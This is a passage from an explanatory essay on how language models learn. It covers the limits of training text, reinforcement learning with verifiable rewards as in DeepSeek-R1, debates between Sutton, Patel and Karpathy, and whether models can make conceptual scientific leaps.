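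A diarist who wrote 500 words a day for fifty years would produce about 9 million words, or roughly 55 megabytes. A simple model of a human brain's synapses takes up 1.7 petabytes, about thirty million times as much. Most of that detail may have nothing to do with her childhood, but a memory she never mentioned or hinted at isn't in the diary. If asked about it, a language model trained on the diary invents an answer, because its training rewarded likely continuations and diaries seldom contain answers like "I don't know."

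This rules out recovering a particular person from her writing. It matters much less for building general intelligence, because other writers usually include what one leaves out. An AI accountant needs to know how to keep accounts but doesn't need any particular accountant's memories. The serious gaps are in things that hardly anyone writes down, such as how tight a bolt feels just before its thread strips.

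### Learning by trial and error

After training a model on text, developers can have it practise, usually by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this an improvement on training from human feedback, because people no longer have to judge each answer.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, explains the procedure. The model, R1-Zero, wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded answers that were correct and in the right format. The training then compared each answer's reward *r* with the rest of its group:

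advantage = (*r* − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the reasoning in the correct answers more likely and the reasoning in the wrong ones less likely.

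R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, well above the average human competitor's. DeepSeek had given the model no worked solutions to imitate in this stage because it suspected that imitating people would stop the model from finding better ways to reason. R1-Zero began to write longer answers, check its steps and try other approaches. However, its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added thousands of examples in a more human style for the finished model, R1.

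Turing's point about rewards helps explain why a model has to learn from text before it learns from rewards. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions in each step and 16 answers to each question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. If the program gave every answer one yes-or-no grade for correctness and another for format, all the grades would fit in about 1.3 megabytes. They could improve a model that already knew a great deal, but they contained far too little information to teach a model English and mathematics from nothing.

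Researchers disagree about whether this training adds abilities or only brings out those the model had already learned from text. If all 16 answers are wrong, they get the same reward, so there is nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports an earlier finding that such training often improves a model's first attempt without widening the range of problems it can solve in many attempts, and sometimes narrows that range. The paper argues that a suitable sequence of problems can take a model past this limit.

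Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, defend the view that the abilities are new. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and the model gets each one right 30 per cent of the time. If practice raises that to 70 per cent, its chance of solving the whole problem changes from

0.3⁵ = 0.0024 to 0.7⁵ = 0.168

With eight attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from about 2 per cent to 77 per cent. A test of the idea used invented systems of algebra that no training text contained. Models were trained only on single operations, then given problems that combined two to five operations. They solved problems they had previously failed, although some individual skills got worse. Their success rate on the combined problems closely followed the product of their success rates on the separate steps.

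Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. Wang and colleagues say a model lacks an ability if it fails however often it tries, which they test with 128 attempts. But a model with a 0.24 per cent chance per attempt would succeed at least once in 128 attempts about 27 per cent of the time, so by that test it would sometimes already have the ability. The difference between 0.24 and 16.8 per cent is still large for a user who wants one correct answer.

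### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019) argued that AI researchers had repeatedly made the mistake of building their own knowledge into programs. This helped for a while, but general methods that used more computing power eventually did better. He called the lesson bitter because researchers prefer methods that resemble their own thinking. His examples included chess, Go and a 1970s speech recognition contest funded by DARPA, the American defence research agency. In that contest, methods that relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation.

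Language models look like another example, since they improve with more computing power and nobody writes their rules by hand. The objection is that training on human text builds in human knowledge. Sutton had written that he wanted AI agents that could discover things as people do, "not which contain what we have discovered", and a model trained on the internet contains a great deal of what people have discovered.

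Sutton is undecided about whether language models follow his lesson. In September 2025, he told Patel in *Richard Sutton* that they use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects them to run out of text and lose to systems that learn from experience. In his view, a model that copies what people say mimics people who have a model of the world without having one itself, and it can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

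Patel defended text as a starting point. He argued that a model trained on a wide range of text gets some answers right from the beginning, so trial and error has something to reinforce. Sutton agreed that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge, but said that in practice this had always turned out badly because they became locked into that approach. He also denied that children learn mainly by imitation. Patel replied with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of seal hunting in the Arctic, which takes too many steps for anyone to work out alone, so young hunters have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted this but considered imitation a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with other animals.

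The record so far favours Patel for open-ended work. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, told Patel about a project there to train agents to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agents pressed keys more or less at random and hardly ever earned a reward, so they didn't learn. Developers now train such agents successfully, but start from a language model. Sutton's view has held up better in games. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, but it had exact rules and could play millions of games quickly.

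David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, now sides with Sutton. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised 1.1 billion dollars in April 2026 and intends to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026). Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investor, says it backed the company's effort to build systems whose learning is not limited by human-generated data.

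### A crude substitute for evolution

Karpathy disagrees with Sutton about where to start. He told Patel in October 2025 that a newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes, which it can't have learned by trial and error. Evolution built in most of that ability. Nobody knows how to rerun evolution, so developers train on text, which Karpathy calls "crappy evolution". This training gives a network enough built-in ability for reinforcement learning to work. He compares the results to ghosts rather than animals because they are purely digital and come from imitating people.

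Patel pointed out that the comparison is imperfect because the genome is far too small to contain what a person knows. Evolution must supply a way of learning, while training on text supplies the knowledge too. Karpathy replied that a network learning to predict text picks up facts, but also develops ways of solving problems and of learning from the text it is given. He suspects the facts are partly a hindrance, because models rely on them and do badly when a task is unlike anything on the internet. He would like to remove most of the knowledge and keep these abilities, which he calls the "cognitive core".

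In Turing's terms, training on text combines the design of the child machine with its education. Human writing was a shortcut in the sense that engineers didn't have to decide what an intelligent machine should know or how it should reason. They still had to choose a network and a training method that could make use of the text.

### New ideas from old text

If language models only copied human output, they should have trouble going beyond it. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test: train a model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it discovers general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, describes an attempt by the independent researcher Michael Hla, who trained a model only on text from before 1900. He gave it observations that had puzzled physicists and one of Einstein's thought experiments. The model once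 suggested that light breaks up into separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but it mostly failed and imitated the language of old physics books.

Levine and colleagues also tested whether their 1930 model could write programs in Python, a language invented about sixty years later. They showed it a few example programs and gave it 100 attempts at each new task. It solved only very simple tasks. For example, after seeing a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

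These failures are weak evidence about the best models of 2026. The 1930 model was trained on 260 billion tokens of text, much of it badly scanned, which is less than a fiftieth of what Llama 3 was trained on. Its successes also call for caution, because some text from after 1930 got into its training data, and the model had information about the United Nations.

Tom Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, thinks that making language models larger won't solve the problem. He grants that they can find patterns in data and are rapidly learning to prove theorems from given premises. But Einstein had very little data that pointed to general relativity, and he couldn't deduce its premises because they were what he was looking for. Zahavy calls finding such premises a jump and says that language models are structurally incapable of it. He suggests that they would need to learn from realistic simulations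 of the physical world. His paper rests on one historical case, so it gives a reason for doubt more than a proof.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't settle the matter. No one had written the proof before, so Claude clearly helped produce something that its training text didn't contain. But mathematicians had stated the problem in 1859, and Zahavy had already accepted that a model might prove theorems from known premises.

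An earlier result is closer to the kind of step he has in mind. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, called this real conceptual progress because the AI had introduced small new abstractions instead of just searching through possibilities. He added that it had still combined ideas from the existing literature. Two months later he and his colleagues gave a model of orbital mechanics several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model produced a different incorrect law for each system.
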